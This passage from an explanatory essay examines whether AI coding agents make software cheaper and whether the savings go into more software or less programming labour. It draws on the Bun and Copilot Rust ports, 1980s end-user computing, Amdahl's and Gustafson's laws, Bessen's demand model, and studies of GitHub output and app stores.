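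GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent shows how much the two measures can differ. The project took about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team shipped 135 releases in that time, more than one a day. GitHub replaced one component at a time, so everyone didn't have to switch to the new program on the same day.

### Rewrites that finished far sooner

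That project is one of several in 2026 with a goal largely fixed in advance, which was to rewrite an existing program in a different programming language without changing what it did. The best documented is the rewrite of Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run.

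*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code from Zig to Rust. Sumner first spent about three hours working out rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, and tested them on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files, with two other agents checking each translation. The new code initially produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner divided among as many as 64 agents. Once the code compiled, the agents worked through the failing tests in the same way. After 11 days, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version.

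Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. The port took 11 days, so by that estimate it was about 33 times faster and, counting only Sumner's own time, took about a hundredth of the labour. Under Basic COCOMO, a project needing a hundredth of the labour would still take about two months. The agents could finish sooner because each had an original file to work from, so dozens of them could work at once without first agreeing on a design.

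The code had been merged, but Sumner wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using the new version on June 17, about 45 days after the port began. On July 8 the public could still get it only as a test version. If the port is timed to June 17, it was about 8 times faster than the one-year estimate, rather than 33 times, although that estimate may not cover the same preparation for release.

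GitHub's project was slower but still far ahead of the old pace. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the runtime to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub estimated that this would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which implies a speedup of roughly four to seven times. By his account, the AI use cost about $120,000 and the project took three weeks of his own time. GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, called this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new code.

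The estimates of how long these jobs would have taken by hand come from engineers whose employers sell the tools. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. But even if Sumner's estimate was three times too high, the port was still about 11 times faster. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who did a smaller port, using agents to translate parts of the JavaScript engine in the Ladybird web browser into about 25,000 lines of Rust. It took two weeks, and he would have expected it to take several months by hand.

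### What an existing program supplies

In a guide to such migrations, Anthropic (2026) lists several reasons they suit AI agents. The old code serves as a detailed specification, and the work splits into thousands of files that agents can translate in parallel. Agents can run tests to check whether the result is right, and every failed test or compiler error becomes the next task, so nobody has to keep deciding what to do.

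Bun was unusually well placed to check its port from Zig to Rust. Its tests contained more than a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against both versions. The developer who ported Ladybird required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output. When Mike Krieger of Anthropic translated an internal tool from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, he had no comparable set of tests, so he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic tasks through both versions and compared the results. Agents then spent four nights writing more tests and fixing what failed.

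A new product has no earlier version to compare it with. Engineer's Codex points out that people often learn by trial and error how such a product should work, and may not know in advance whether a feature should exist. Faster coding helps them try things, but someone still has to judge the results. With an existing program, most of these questions are already settled, so the scope is also less likely to grow during the work.

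OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers built with agents from an empty repository. It reached about a million lines in five months, while Bun's port added about as many in 11 days. The port was faster, as one would expect of a project that had a specification to work from. But the comparison is not a fair test of how much a specification helps, because OpenAI's team began with the older GPT-5 and had to invent a product, and line counts measure work only roughly.

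Old code is an imperfect specification because some of its behaviour is not written down or tested. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it. His team has fixed all of them. One came from a line that looked nearly the same in both languages. In Zig, the line ran a check and a useful step inside it every time. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the version that users receive, so the useful step was left out too.

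This is a larger problem for organisations with old systems and few tests. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Van Deursen criticised a Microsoft job advertisement whose goal was one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. He thought it dangerously naive to suggest that AI would let a few engineers modernise a system of several million lines in months. Bun's port reached the advertised pace, but Bun is smaller than the systems he had in mind, many of which are in government and finance, and its tests were exceptionally thorough.

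### Would anyone have paid the old price?

Sumner says of Bun, "We never would've done that." He could not consider a year without new features or security fixes, and the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. His earlier decisions support this, since the team had planned to enforce safer memory handling through coding rules and had already begun adding the necessary types to the Zig code.

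Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's broader conclusion that agents made "an entire category of project feasible". Anthropic similarly reports that the benefits of leaving Zig would not have justified the cost even one quarter earlier.

People rewrote some programs even when doing so was more expensive. Downie began moving DasBlog, a blogging program with about 40,000 lines of C#, to a new framework by hand in 2017. Netscape rewrote its browser from scratch, which the programmer Joel Spolsky in 2000 called the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Cheaper rewriting added to this demand by making rewrites worthwhile for larger programs and for less urgent reasons, such as Krieger's wish to avoid a 30-minute wait whenever his team prepared a release.

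The ports are therefore good evidence that agents can finish a fixed job much sooner, but poor evidence that companies spend less time on software as a result. If the tools had not improved, Bun's team would not have done the rewrite, so the port, which used $165,000 worth of AI, was an additional project. The port may eventually save work by preventing bugs, but that is separate from the year that Sumner's comparison suggests it saved.

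Bun's team kept working after it met the fixed goal. It did 11 rounds of security review, began testing its parsers around the clock with automatically generated input, and made the program about 20 percent smaller on Linux and Windows. At GitHub, the rest of the team kept adding to the Copilot software throughout the rewrite.

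## Why would savings go into more software, and when does that stop?

The simplest reason for savings to go into more software is that many organisations already have work waiting. Bun's developers, for example, wanted safer memory handling long before agents made a rewrite affordable. People also enlarge projects to fill the time they have, write small programs that nobody would have paid a programmer to write, and add features because a competitor did.

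### Jobs waiting for a lower price

In the early 1980s a large company usually had a central data processing department that wrote its programs, and managers elsewhere in the company queued for its time. The visible backlog was the systems they had requested but not yet received, and the invisible backlog was everything they wanted but had not requested, often because the queue was so long. *User Managers' Systems Needs* (Alloway and Quillard, 1983) surveyed more than 500 of these managers and found an "overwhelming" demand for new systems, often of different kinds from the ones they had. According to the study's listing on the bookseller AbeBooks, most existing systems handled transactions, while many important tasks called for tools to look up and analyse information.

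A survey of wishes is weak evidence of demand, because managers give up nothing by wishing for a system. Stronger evidence comes from what people did when they could avoid the queue. In *The Management of End User Computing*, Rockart and Flannery (1981) interviewed about thirty computer users at a large manufacturer they called APEX. Its staff could run programs from their own terminals on a shared central computer, mostly in APL, a compact language suited to writing small programs quickly. One APL programmer said that a user who went to the traditional department instead would wait at least eight months for work to begin, and that design and programming might then take years.

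Use of the shared system grew almost 25 percent a year over five years, while APEX's total data processing budget grew 10 percent a year, roughly the rate of inflation at the time. Each user had a computing budget, and people throughout the company overspent theirs, which suggests they were willing to pay for the extra use. The case doesn't show how strongly demand responded to price, though, because APL also gave people faster results and more control. Some of them kept a quick APL prototype for years when a version in COBOL, the standard business language, would have been cheaper to run.

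Some demand appears only once people have the tools. Sisson's *Managing Microcomputers and End-User Computing* describes a steel company where nobody could explain why profits varied from month to month. The company reported costs and profits only by product line, and a single line made up 60 percent of its business. A cost analyst with access to a terminal and the invoice data worked out the profitability of individual products in a few days, which explained the variation. Nobody would have requested that program beforehand, because the analyst had to explore the data to learn what to ask.

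Backlogs have persisted through several generations of better tools. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a press release for the software company Appian, published by Data Centre Solutions, put the average backlog of planned IT projects at 3 to 12 months and said the situation was getting worse because demand was growing faster than IT budgets. If queues are about as long as APEX's was, and departments now complete far more work each month, the queues must contain far more work. That comparison is rough, and Appian benefits from publicity about backlogs because it sells tools for building software with little code. Some projects also fail for reasons that cheaper code would not fix. CIO Dive reported on a survey of 1,002 decision-makers, also for Appian, in which six in ten leaders had cancelled a digital project because they could not get the data it needed.

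### Filling the time available

People often decide how long they are willing to wait and then do as much as they can in that time. The best-known version of this argument is about computers with many processors. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that such machines would disappoint, because part of every program has to run one step at a time. If that serial part takes a share s of the running time on one processor, then N processors speed up the program by

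speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

With a serial share of 1 percent and 1,024 processors, the speedup is only 91. Even with unlimited processors it could not exceed 100.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and the flow of a fluid. He objected that Amdahl's formula keeps the problem the same size, which he thought people did only in academic research. Engineers who get a faster machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, and adjust them until the program takes about as long as they want it to. The serial work, such as loading the program, hardly grows. If s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then

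scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s′.

With s′ at 1 percent and 1,024 processors, this gives 1,014.

The two formulas seem to give conflicting answers for the same program because the 1 percent means something different in each. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) points out that Amdahl measured the serial share on one processor, while Gustafson measured it on the parallel machine. Suppose a run on 1,024 processors takes 100 seconds, of which one is serial. A single processor would need 1 + 99 × 1,024 = 101,377 seconds, so by Amdahl's measure the serial share is about 0.001 percent. Amdahl's formula then gives a speedup of 1,014, the same as Gustafson's. Shi concluded that there is only one law and that Gustafson was wrong to think he had found an exception to it.

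Shi was right about the algebra, but this doesn't refute Gustafson's claim that people use extra processors to solve larger problems. If a program's serial share is 1 percent by Amdahl's measure, going from 1,024 to 2,048 processors shortens the run by less than 5 percent. In the original running time, the larger machine could do twice as much parallel work, so the user has much more to gain by enlarging the problem than by finishing sooner. Gustafson offered three programs and his own experience as evidence that users do enlarge it, but no data on their choices.

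A software team can face a similar choice. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two for planning and approval and eight for coding, and a tool makes coding four times faster. The team can now finish the same program in four weeks, which is 2.5 times as fast. If planning and approval take two weeks however large the program is, the team could instead use the full ten weeks to write four times as much code. But if planning and approval grow in proportion to the code, the team can write only 2.5 times as much in ten weeks, the same gain as from finishing early. Gustafson's argument depends on overheads that stay the same size, but testing and review usually grow with a program, so the argument applies to software only in part.

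### People who program without being programmers

Spreadsheets let millions of people make small programs for themselves. A loan officer who wants to compare repayments at five interest rates can write the formulas in a few minutes but would never have waited eight months for a programmer to write them. Sisson quotes a Bank of America official in the 1980s who wondered how all the bank's loan officers were making decisions with their IBM PCs and VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program.

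Estimates of how many people do end-user programming are less solid than they look. In 1995 Barry Boehm, who created the COCOMO model, predicted that 55 million Americans would do it by 2005. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* traced the number to its source and found that it was an estimate of everyone who used a computer in a business. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) improved on Boehm's method and projected 90 million computer users in American workplaces by 2012, of whom more than 55 million would use spreadsheets or databases. This figure is about the same as Boehm's, but it refers to people who might program. The number who do is smaller, because many people only read or fill in spreadsheets that someone else made.

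*End User Software Engineering* compares those 55 million people with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. If each of them spent one hour a week writing formulas, together they would program for almost half as many hours as 3 million professionals working 40-hour weeks. Employment figures for programmers leave out this work.

APEX shows another way that programming can spread without appearing in those figures. There, 70 to 80 percent of users did no programming, although Rockart and Flannery had expected to find people writing their own programs. About 10 percent wrote programs for their own use. Most of the others belonged to small support groups within departments such as corporate planning, and several members of these groups spent more than 80 percent of their time coding. The organisation chart listed them as "financial analysts" or "market researchers". APEX strictly limited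 the number of staff in its official programming groups, but other departments could hire or train as many of these people as they could afford. One manager recalled that people had written their own programs when APL was new, and gradually stopped as the support groups formed.

### Competition, rising standards and bloat

Competition can push companies to spend their savings on more software even when they had no backlog of programs to write. Suppose two banks could each save $1 million a year because their mobile apps now cost less to develop. If one spends the million on new features and wins customers worth $2 million from the other, the second bank will probably match it. Once both have spent the money, neither has gained customers or kept the saving. Their customers have better apps and may soon expect the new features from any bank.

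There is little direct evidence for this. Appian's founder, Matthew Calkins, told CIO Dive that new regulations and rising customer expectations were forcing companies to change their systems, but his company sells the tools they would use. Bun's extra security reviews after its port are a small example of standards rising without obvious pressure from a rival.

In his 1995 article *A Plea for Lean Software*, the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth blamed the growth of software on faster hardware, which made wasteful programs tolerable, and on customers who could not tell essential features from ones that were nice to have. Around 1970 a text editor could fit into about 8,000 bytes of memory. By the 1990s editors needed a hundred times as much, but Wirth did not believe they were anywhere near a hundred times as useful. He and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht had built a compact operating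 system, Oberon, to show that much less code could do the job.

Some of what Wirth called waste saves money. When memory is cheap, paying a programmer to spend a week making a program smaller may cost more than the memory is worth. In that case cheap hardware has replaced careful programming, and the extra code isn't evidence about demand. Unwanted features are harder to assess, because someone who buys an office package pays one price for everything in it, and the sale doesn't show which features they would have paid for separately. Wirth's explanation is therefore quite plausible for large commercial packages. It is much less plausible for spreadsheet formulas or the programs at APEX, where the people who wanted a program wrote it themselves or paid for it from their own budgets.

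### How demand runs out

Even genuine demand can run out. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, explains this with a model in which people have many possible uses for a product, and each use is worth a different amount to them. They buy the product for every use that is worth more than its price. If D(p) is the quantity they buy at price p, and f(p) is the density of uses worth just that price, then the elasticity of demand is

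e = p × f(p) / D(p).

When the price is high, few uses are worth paying for, so D(p) is small and even a modest price cut increases sales by a large percentage. When the price is low, people already buy the product for most of their uses, so a further cut adds little.

Take a hundred possible programs, with values to their buyers spread evenly from zero to $100,000.

| Price of a program | Programs built | Elasticity | Total spending |
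|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 10 | 9.0 | $0.9 million |
| $70,000 | 30 | 2.3 | $2.1 million |
| $50,000 | 50 | 1.0 | $2.5 million |
| $30,000 | 70 | 0.43 | $2.1 million |
| $10,000 | 90 | 0.11 | $0.9 million |

If wages stay the same and labour is the only cost, programming labour rises and falls with total spending. As the price per program falls, labour peaks at $50,000, where the elasticity is 1, and then shrinks even though people keep building more programs. A sudden fall in price can skip the peak. If the price drops from $70,000 straight to $10,000, the number of programs triples while the labour needed to write them falls by more than half.

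Bessen fitted the model to American data on cotton, steel and cars. His estimate of the elasticity for steel fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Cotton cloth followed the same pattern. Each industry added workers for decades while productivity rose rapidly, and later shed them. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while the number at steelworks fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand, and some to foreign trade, especially since the mid-1990s.

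The elasticities depend partly on how he set up the model. He assumed that the values of different uses follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which makes the elasticity fall as the price falls. He also assumed a fixed maximum quantity that people would want even if the product were free, and with any such maximum, total spending must eventually shrink as the price approaches zero. The rise and fall in employment doesn't depend on these assumptions, and it shows that demand in all three industries at first grew faster than productivity and later more slowly.

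People disagree about whether demand for software has a comparable maximum. Schmidt quotes Mike Grouchy, who calls it "closer to infinite than fixed". New devices and new kinds of business keep creating uses for software, and Bessen accepted that AI might lead to products that meet unmet needs. But even if demand were unlimited, programming labour would keep growing only while the elasticity of demand stayed above 1. For example, a million additional uses worth a few dollars each would employ very few programmers.

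Bessen limited his forecast to the next 10 or 20 years because he thought markets that were still growing might be saturated after that. He argued that while demand is elastic, faster technical progress makes employment grow faster. By the same reasoning, faster progress brings saturation sooner. Demand for cotton took more than a century to go from highly elastic to almost completely inelastic, but the price of cotton also took that long to fall.

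### Maintenance and budgets

Growth can also stop while plenty of demand remains, because maintaining existing programs takes up programmers' time. In 1974 the programmers in IBM Canada's information systems division spent 70 percent of their time maintaining old programs, according to EDP Analyzer (1981). This was partly why they could not respond to requests as quickly as they wanted, and the company set up a small centre to help other staff write their own programs.

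A tool that doubled the speed of writing new programs would have saved such a division only 15 percent of its labour. Suppose it had ten programmers, seven on maintenance and three writing new programs. If the three used the tool to write twice as many programs a year, and each program stayed in use as long as before, the company would eventually have twice as many programs to maintain, which would take fourteen people. The division would have to hire, retire old programs sooner, or reduce the labour each program needs for maintenance. Coding agents can do some maintenance, so it may limit growth less now, but it will still be a limit when a tool is better at writing code than at maintaining it.

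Senior managers may end the expansion first. Rockart and Flannery describe a pattern common to many companies' early business systems. A few successes led to a rush of new projects, and overworked, inexperienced programmers produced expensive, badly documented programs, often far behind schedule. Top managers then cut many projects and demanded strict justification for the rest, often ending worthwhile work along with the waste.

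Rockart and Flannery feared that programs written outside the official departments would go the same way. At APEX, for example, one model set regional sales targets, which were used to calculate salespeople's bonuses, but the only person who maintained it had not documented it.

### Has programming used more labour?

The Jevons pattern requires total programming labour to rise, and in the United States it has risen a great deal. Sisson put the number of data processing professionals in the mid-1980s at 300,000, while Bessen's 2026 report gives a figure of 2.5 million software developers for that February. The occupations are defined differently and Sisson gives no source, so the eightfold increase is only a rough guide. But total American employment grew by only about half over the same period, and differing definitions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. By Bessen's figures, the number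 of developers was still rising by about 3 percent a year from 2022 through 2025. Programming became cheaper and used more labour, as Jevons would have predicted, though cheaper hardware and rising incomes may account for much of the increase.

Figures for software investment and prices are a less independent check than they look, because American statisticians value a program that a company writes for its own use at what it cost to make, which is mostly programmers' pay. If a bank used to spend $2 million on a payroll system and can now build the same system for $1 million, recorded investment falls by half. If the bank doubles the system's scope instead, recorded investment stays at $2 million.

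Adjusting for prices doesn't necessarily solve the problem. To turn spending into a quantity of software, statisticians divide it by a price index. If the index for in-house software follows programmers' wages, it will not fall when programmers become more productive. The resulting "real output" then measures hours of work more than software, and an elasticity calculated from it would mean little. This matters less for the question of labour, since spending on in-house software is close to a direct measure of what programmers earn, but that spending largely repeats what the employment figures already show.

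AI tools are now weakening the link between spending and labour. Bun's port used $165,000 worth of AI and very little human time. As more software spending goes to companies that run AI models, the total can rise while the hours people spend programming fall.

### Could software multiply without more developers?

Schmidt predicts more software and fewer developers because, he argues, AI removes the operator. More steam engines meant more jobs because every new engine needed people to tend it. He also quotes the writer David Jayatillake, who expects demand for software engineering to explode but doubts that demand for "software engineers, as we've known them" will do the same.

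Bessen's model doesn't rule this out. It could happen if the price falls past the point where demand is elastic, or if new programs need no programmer at all. Bessen considered complete automation of an occupation rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. When software took over much of the work of searching legal documents for evidence, the number of paralegals went up. But he based his forecast on AI systems that, in 2018, still failed badly at many of the tasks people do. Coding agents have since taken over much more of a programmer's work than he expected machines to do in the near term.

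The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. Raymond and Dillon found that technical hiring fell at firms using GitHub Copilot, which supports Schmidt, but the number of developers reached a record in early 2026. His claim that companies lack ideas more than developers also fits poorly with the backlogs of the 1980s, when managers had many more ideas than the central departments could handle. He might reply that the backlogs prove his point, since the ideas belonged to the managers, who can now build the programs themselves.

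APEX is a useful test of that reply, because its staff had tools for building their own programs, and most of them ended up relying on a colleague who was good at it. If the same thing happens with coding agents, programming jobs will grow under other titles, and figures for software developers won't include them. Unlike APL, though, agents let people describe what they want in ordinary language. A teacher who uses one to make a gradebook may never need a programmer's help. But a company whose bonuses depend on a program that one analyst made with an agent will probably still want someone who understands how it works.

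## What has happened to software output since AI agents began writing code?

Developers who start using AI agents write several times as much code as before but publish only slightly more releases. App stores are receiving far more new apps, but in total these get no more early use than the smaller batches that came before them.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It follows more than 100,000 developers through their public activity on GitHub and Microsoft's records of Copilot use, and compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete, the only AI feature in GitHub Copilot in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, work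 on a task alone and return a set of changes.

The study matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. It avoided matches from the same year because many of those developers would have been using AI privately. Each match also had to have been at work on the corresponding day, since people often try a new tool when they are busy. The study then compared the two developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, measuring each against that developer's own average in the 11 weeks before adoption.

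The table shows the average increases. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for a project's maintainers to accept, and a release is a version packaged for users. The last column is the total for the three generations, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
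| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Commits rose by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. A project here means any repository a developer worked on during the week, so the increase does not necessarily mean new programs. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases themselves. The other release figures cover only the minority of developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, so they leave out anyone who used an agent to publish a first program.

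These percentages describe the average developer, not total output. Developers who had written little before adoption had the largest percentage gains. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged less than one commit every two weeks, and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 a week. If each quarter of developers is weighted by its earlier activity, the combined gain from all three generations falls from 180 percent to roughly 100 percent, so total commits by these developers would have about doubled.

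### Were these developers about to be busy anyway?

Developers were not assigned agents at random. A developer may start using one because a large project is about to begin, and the extra work would then look like an effect of the agent. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopters of each product made many more commits at first, but 21 to 30 weeks later the increase was only 14 percent for GitHub Pro, which Demirer and colleagues regard as no lasting effect, and 23 percent for Docker. The increase for interactive agents over the same period was 109 percent.

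Other evidence also suggests that the tools made a real difference. Adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. The 36 percent estimate for autocomplete is not far from the 26 percent that earlier field experiments found. Among people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By then, any busy spell that had led them to try the tool should have been over.

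The size of the effect is still uncertain. The study matched developers by commits, but adopters differed from their matches in other ways. Before adoption, the median Claude Code adopter changed 1,618 lines a week, compared with 468 for the matched developers. To count as a Claude Code user, someone had to publish an instruction file for it, which suggests more serious use than trying it out. Claude Code's users increased their commits by 199 percent and users of Copilot's interactive agent by 43 percent, but the study cannot show how much of that gap comes from the tools rather than the people using them. Because the matches come from a year earlier, the estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed between the two years.

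The result for releases is the least certain. Releases rose 29 percent among Claude Code's users, but the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex are close to zero. The finding that gains are smaller for releases than for code is more reliable than any single number in the table, because a busy period would tend to raise every row.

### Bottlenecks or bigger releases?

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do the later steps. Someone has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when to release it. They describe this with a model in which software passes through six layers, from lines of code up to releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with human effort. If the layer below produces A times as much while human effort stays the same, the layer's own output grows by a factor of

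G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between human effort and input from the layer below. The weight θ is the percentage by which the layer's output rises when that input rises by one percent. Demirer and colleagues estimated both from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75.

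An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If AI doubles the supply of code in a single layer with equal weights (θ = 0.5), the layer's output grows by a factor of (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.21. If AI supplies unlimited code, the first term vanishes and the factor is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Doubling the code therefore raises the layer's output by about 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only about 26 percent.

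With the fitted weight of 0.75, the ceiling for one layer is higher, at 59 percent. But five such layers separate lines of code from releases, and applying the formula five times shows that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent, roughly as much as autocomplete did. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, so by this model they must also help with later steps, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

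The ceiling holds only if human effort stays the same at every layer. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which allows a larger gain.

The low elasticity also depends heavily on the line counts. Autocomplete raised lines by 228 percent but files by only 51 percent, and this first drop lowers the estimate. If the calculation starts from files, a model with an elasticity of 1 fits the four remaining measures about equally well. In that model, each layer passes on 65 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and there is no ceiling. Padding could have inflated the autocomplete figures, since developers can accept long-winded suggestions, although Demirer and colleagues argue that it cannot have because developers accept or reject each one.

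Releases may also have grown only weakly because each one now contains more. With commits at 2.8 times their old level and releases at 1.3 times, there are more than twice as many commits per release. A team that publishes a new version every month would show no increase in releases, even if it used the saving to add more to each one. The model treats final output as the quality of the released software, but the data only cover the number of releases. Bigger releases and bottlenecks could both produce the pattern in the table, and the study can't separate them.

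### Code that is harder to change

Some of the extra code makes later work slower. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose 29 percent on average, and commits rose less than 3 percent, within the margin of error.

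The effect on quality lasted longer. A standard score for how hard code is to understand rose 42 percent, and warnings from an automatic checker rose 30 percent. The score is a total for the whole program, so it rises whenever a program grows, but He and colleagues adjusted for the number of lines. Their models suggest that the accumulated complexity and warnings were a major reason the projects slowed down again.

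Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found gains that lasted at least 30 weeks. The results may differ partly because most of the Cursor projects adopted the tool between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker. Demirer and colleagues also measured output per developer rather than per project. A developer can spread extra work over several projects, so their total output can stay high while the pace of each project returns to normal.

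If complexity keeps rising, some of today's extra output will create maintenance work later, which may limit how much new software people can take on, as it did at IBM Canada in the 1970s.

### Packages and repositories

Counts of public software also grew faster in 2025, though the size of the change varied by programming language. Malo and colleagues tracked new packages, which are pieces of code published for others to reuse, in the main catalogues for several languages. The number of new Python packages grew 26 percent a year before ChatGPT, 1 percent a year from December 2022 to January 2025, and 23 percent a year after coding agents arrived in February 2025, so Python only returned to roughly its earlier pace. In the Rust catalogue, the rates for the same periods were 39, 19 and 123 percent.

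Much of this could be junk, so Malo and colleagues also counted only the packages that passed a simple test, such as a second release within 90 days for Python. Growth in those packages also sped up. They could not establish that agents were the cause. The best-fitting date for the change differs between catalogues, and interest rates, hiring and American tax rules for software development changed in the same period.

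Activity on GitHub rose more uniformly. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded new work 80 percent more often than a year earlier, whereas growth had previously averaged 15 percent a year. Uploads rose in 99 percent of the 184 economies in the data. People created 67 percent more public repositories over twelve months than over the previous twelve. GitHub also gained 13.7 million accounts in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice its usual quarterly number in 2023 and 2024, so part of the growth comes from new people rather than from existing developers working faster. In September 2026, about 16.5 million public commits credited an AI tool, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

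Few of these repositories will find an audience, but that was also true of earlier ones. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10.3 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark.

Koren and colleagues argue that AI could eventually shrink the supply of free software. The people who maintain it often earn money or a reputation from users who read their documentation, report bugs and ask questions. When an agent chooses and installs a package, the user may never visit the project's pages. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a tool for styling web pages, kept rising while its creator reported that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent. In Koren and colleagues' model, the lost attention outweighs the savings from cheaper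 development unless maintainers find another way to get paid. The number of new packages has not fallen so far, but that count would not show whether maintainers were neglecting old ones.

### More apps, no more users

App stores are better for finding software that people use, because they record downloads or ratings as well as launches. Demirer and colleagues collected data from four marketplaces up to May 2026. They found no increase in new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. The other three changed as follows.

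| Store | New apps per month before | Latest monthly figure | Share with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | 100,000 (April 2026) | 79% → 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | 60,000 (mid-2026) | slight rise |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | 13,000 (mid-2026) | 18% → 31% |

An app counts as having almost no users if, in its first three months, it gets fewer than ten ratings on the App Store, fewer than 100 downloads on Google Play or fewer than ten on the Chrome Web Store. The shares are for apps launched in 2025.

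The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020, so the recent rise is a partial recovery. The number of new Chrome extensions began to increase in 2024, before agents were common. Extensions are small, so autocomplete alone may have made them easier to write.

Total early use of new software did not grow. On the App Store and Google Play, each month's new apps together received about as many ratings or downloads in their first three months in 2025 as in 2024. On the Chrome Web Store, the total fell, continuing a decline that began before agents arrived.

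One explanation is that many of the extra apps are poor. AI makes it easy to write and publish a program, but somebody still has to test it, polish it and work out what users want. Cheaper programming should also lead people to build less valuable projects, because they had already built most of those worth building at the old cost.

The other explanation is that users have not found the new apps. They discover apps through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and they don't have more time to try apps just because developers publish more. A good app may also need several rounds of improvement before it spreads. If the problem is slow discovery rather than bad apps, apps from 2025 should gain users well after their first three months. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data and could not tell the two explanations apart.

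They did conclude that the extra apps had not given users a closer match to what they wanted, because the share of apps reaching even a small audience had fallen. That conclusion is too strong, since the number of such apps can rise while their share falls. On the App Store, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent. If launches doubled meanwhile, the number of apps reaching that level still rose by a third. Some users may have switched to a new app that suits them better, which would leave total use unchanged.

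A large part of software also never appears in app stores. This includes companies' internal tools and programs that can fully succeed with one user, such as a gradebook that a teacher makes for one class.

### Building instead of buying

Malo and colleagues found little sign of a general switch from buying programs to writing them in-house, which many companies would by now be making if writing code were the main cost of software. The cost of the cheapest AI run that could solve at least 60 percent of the exercises in Aider, a coding benchmark, fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 in August 2025. Yet between 2022 and 2025, the share of American software investment that went into programs firms wrote for their own use slipped from 14.0 to 13.3 percent, while packaged software's share rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent. The in-house figure largely follows programmers' pay, so it would not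 reflect extra software built by a company's existing staff.

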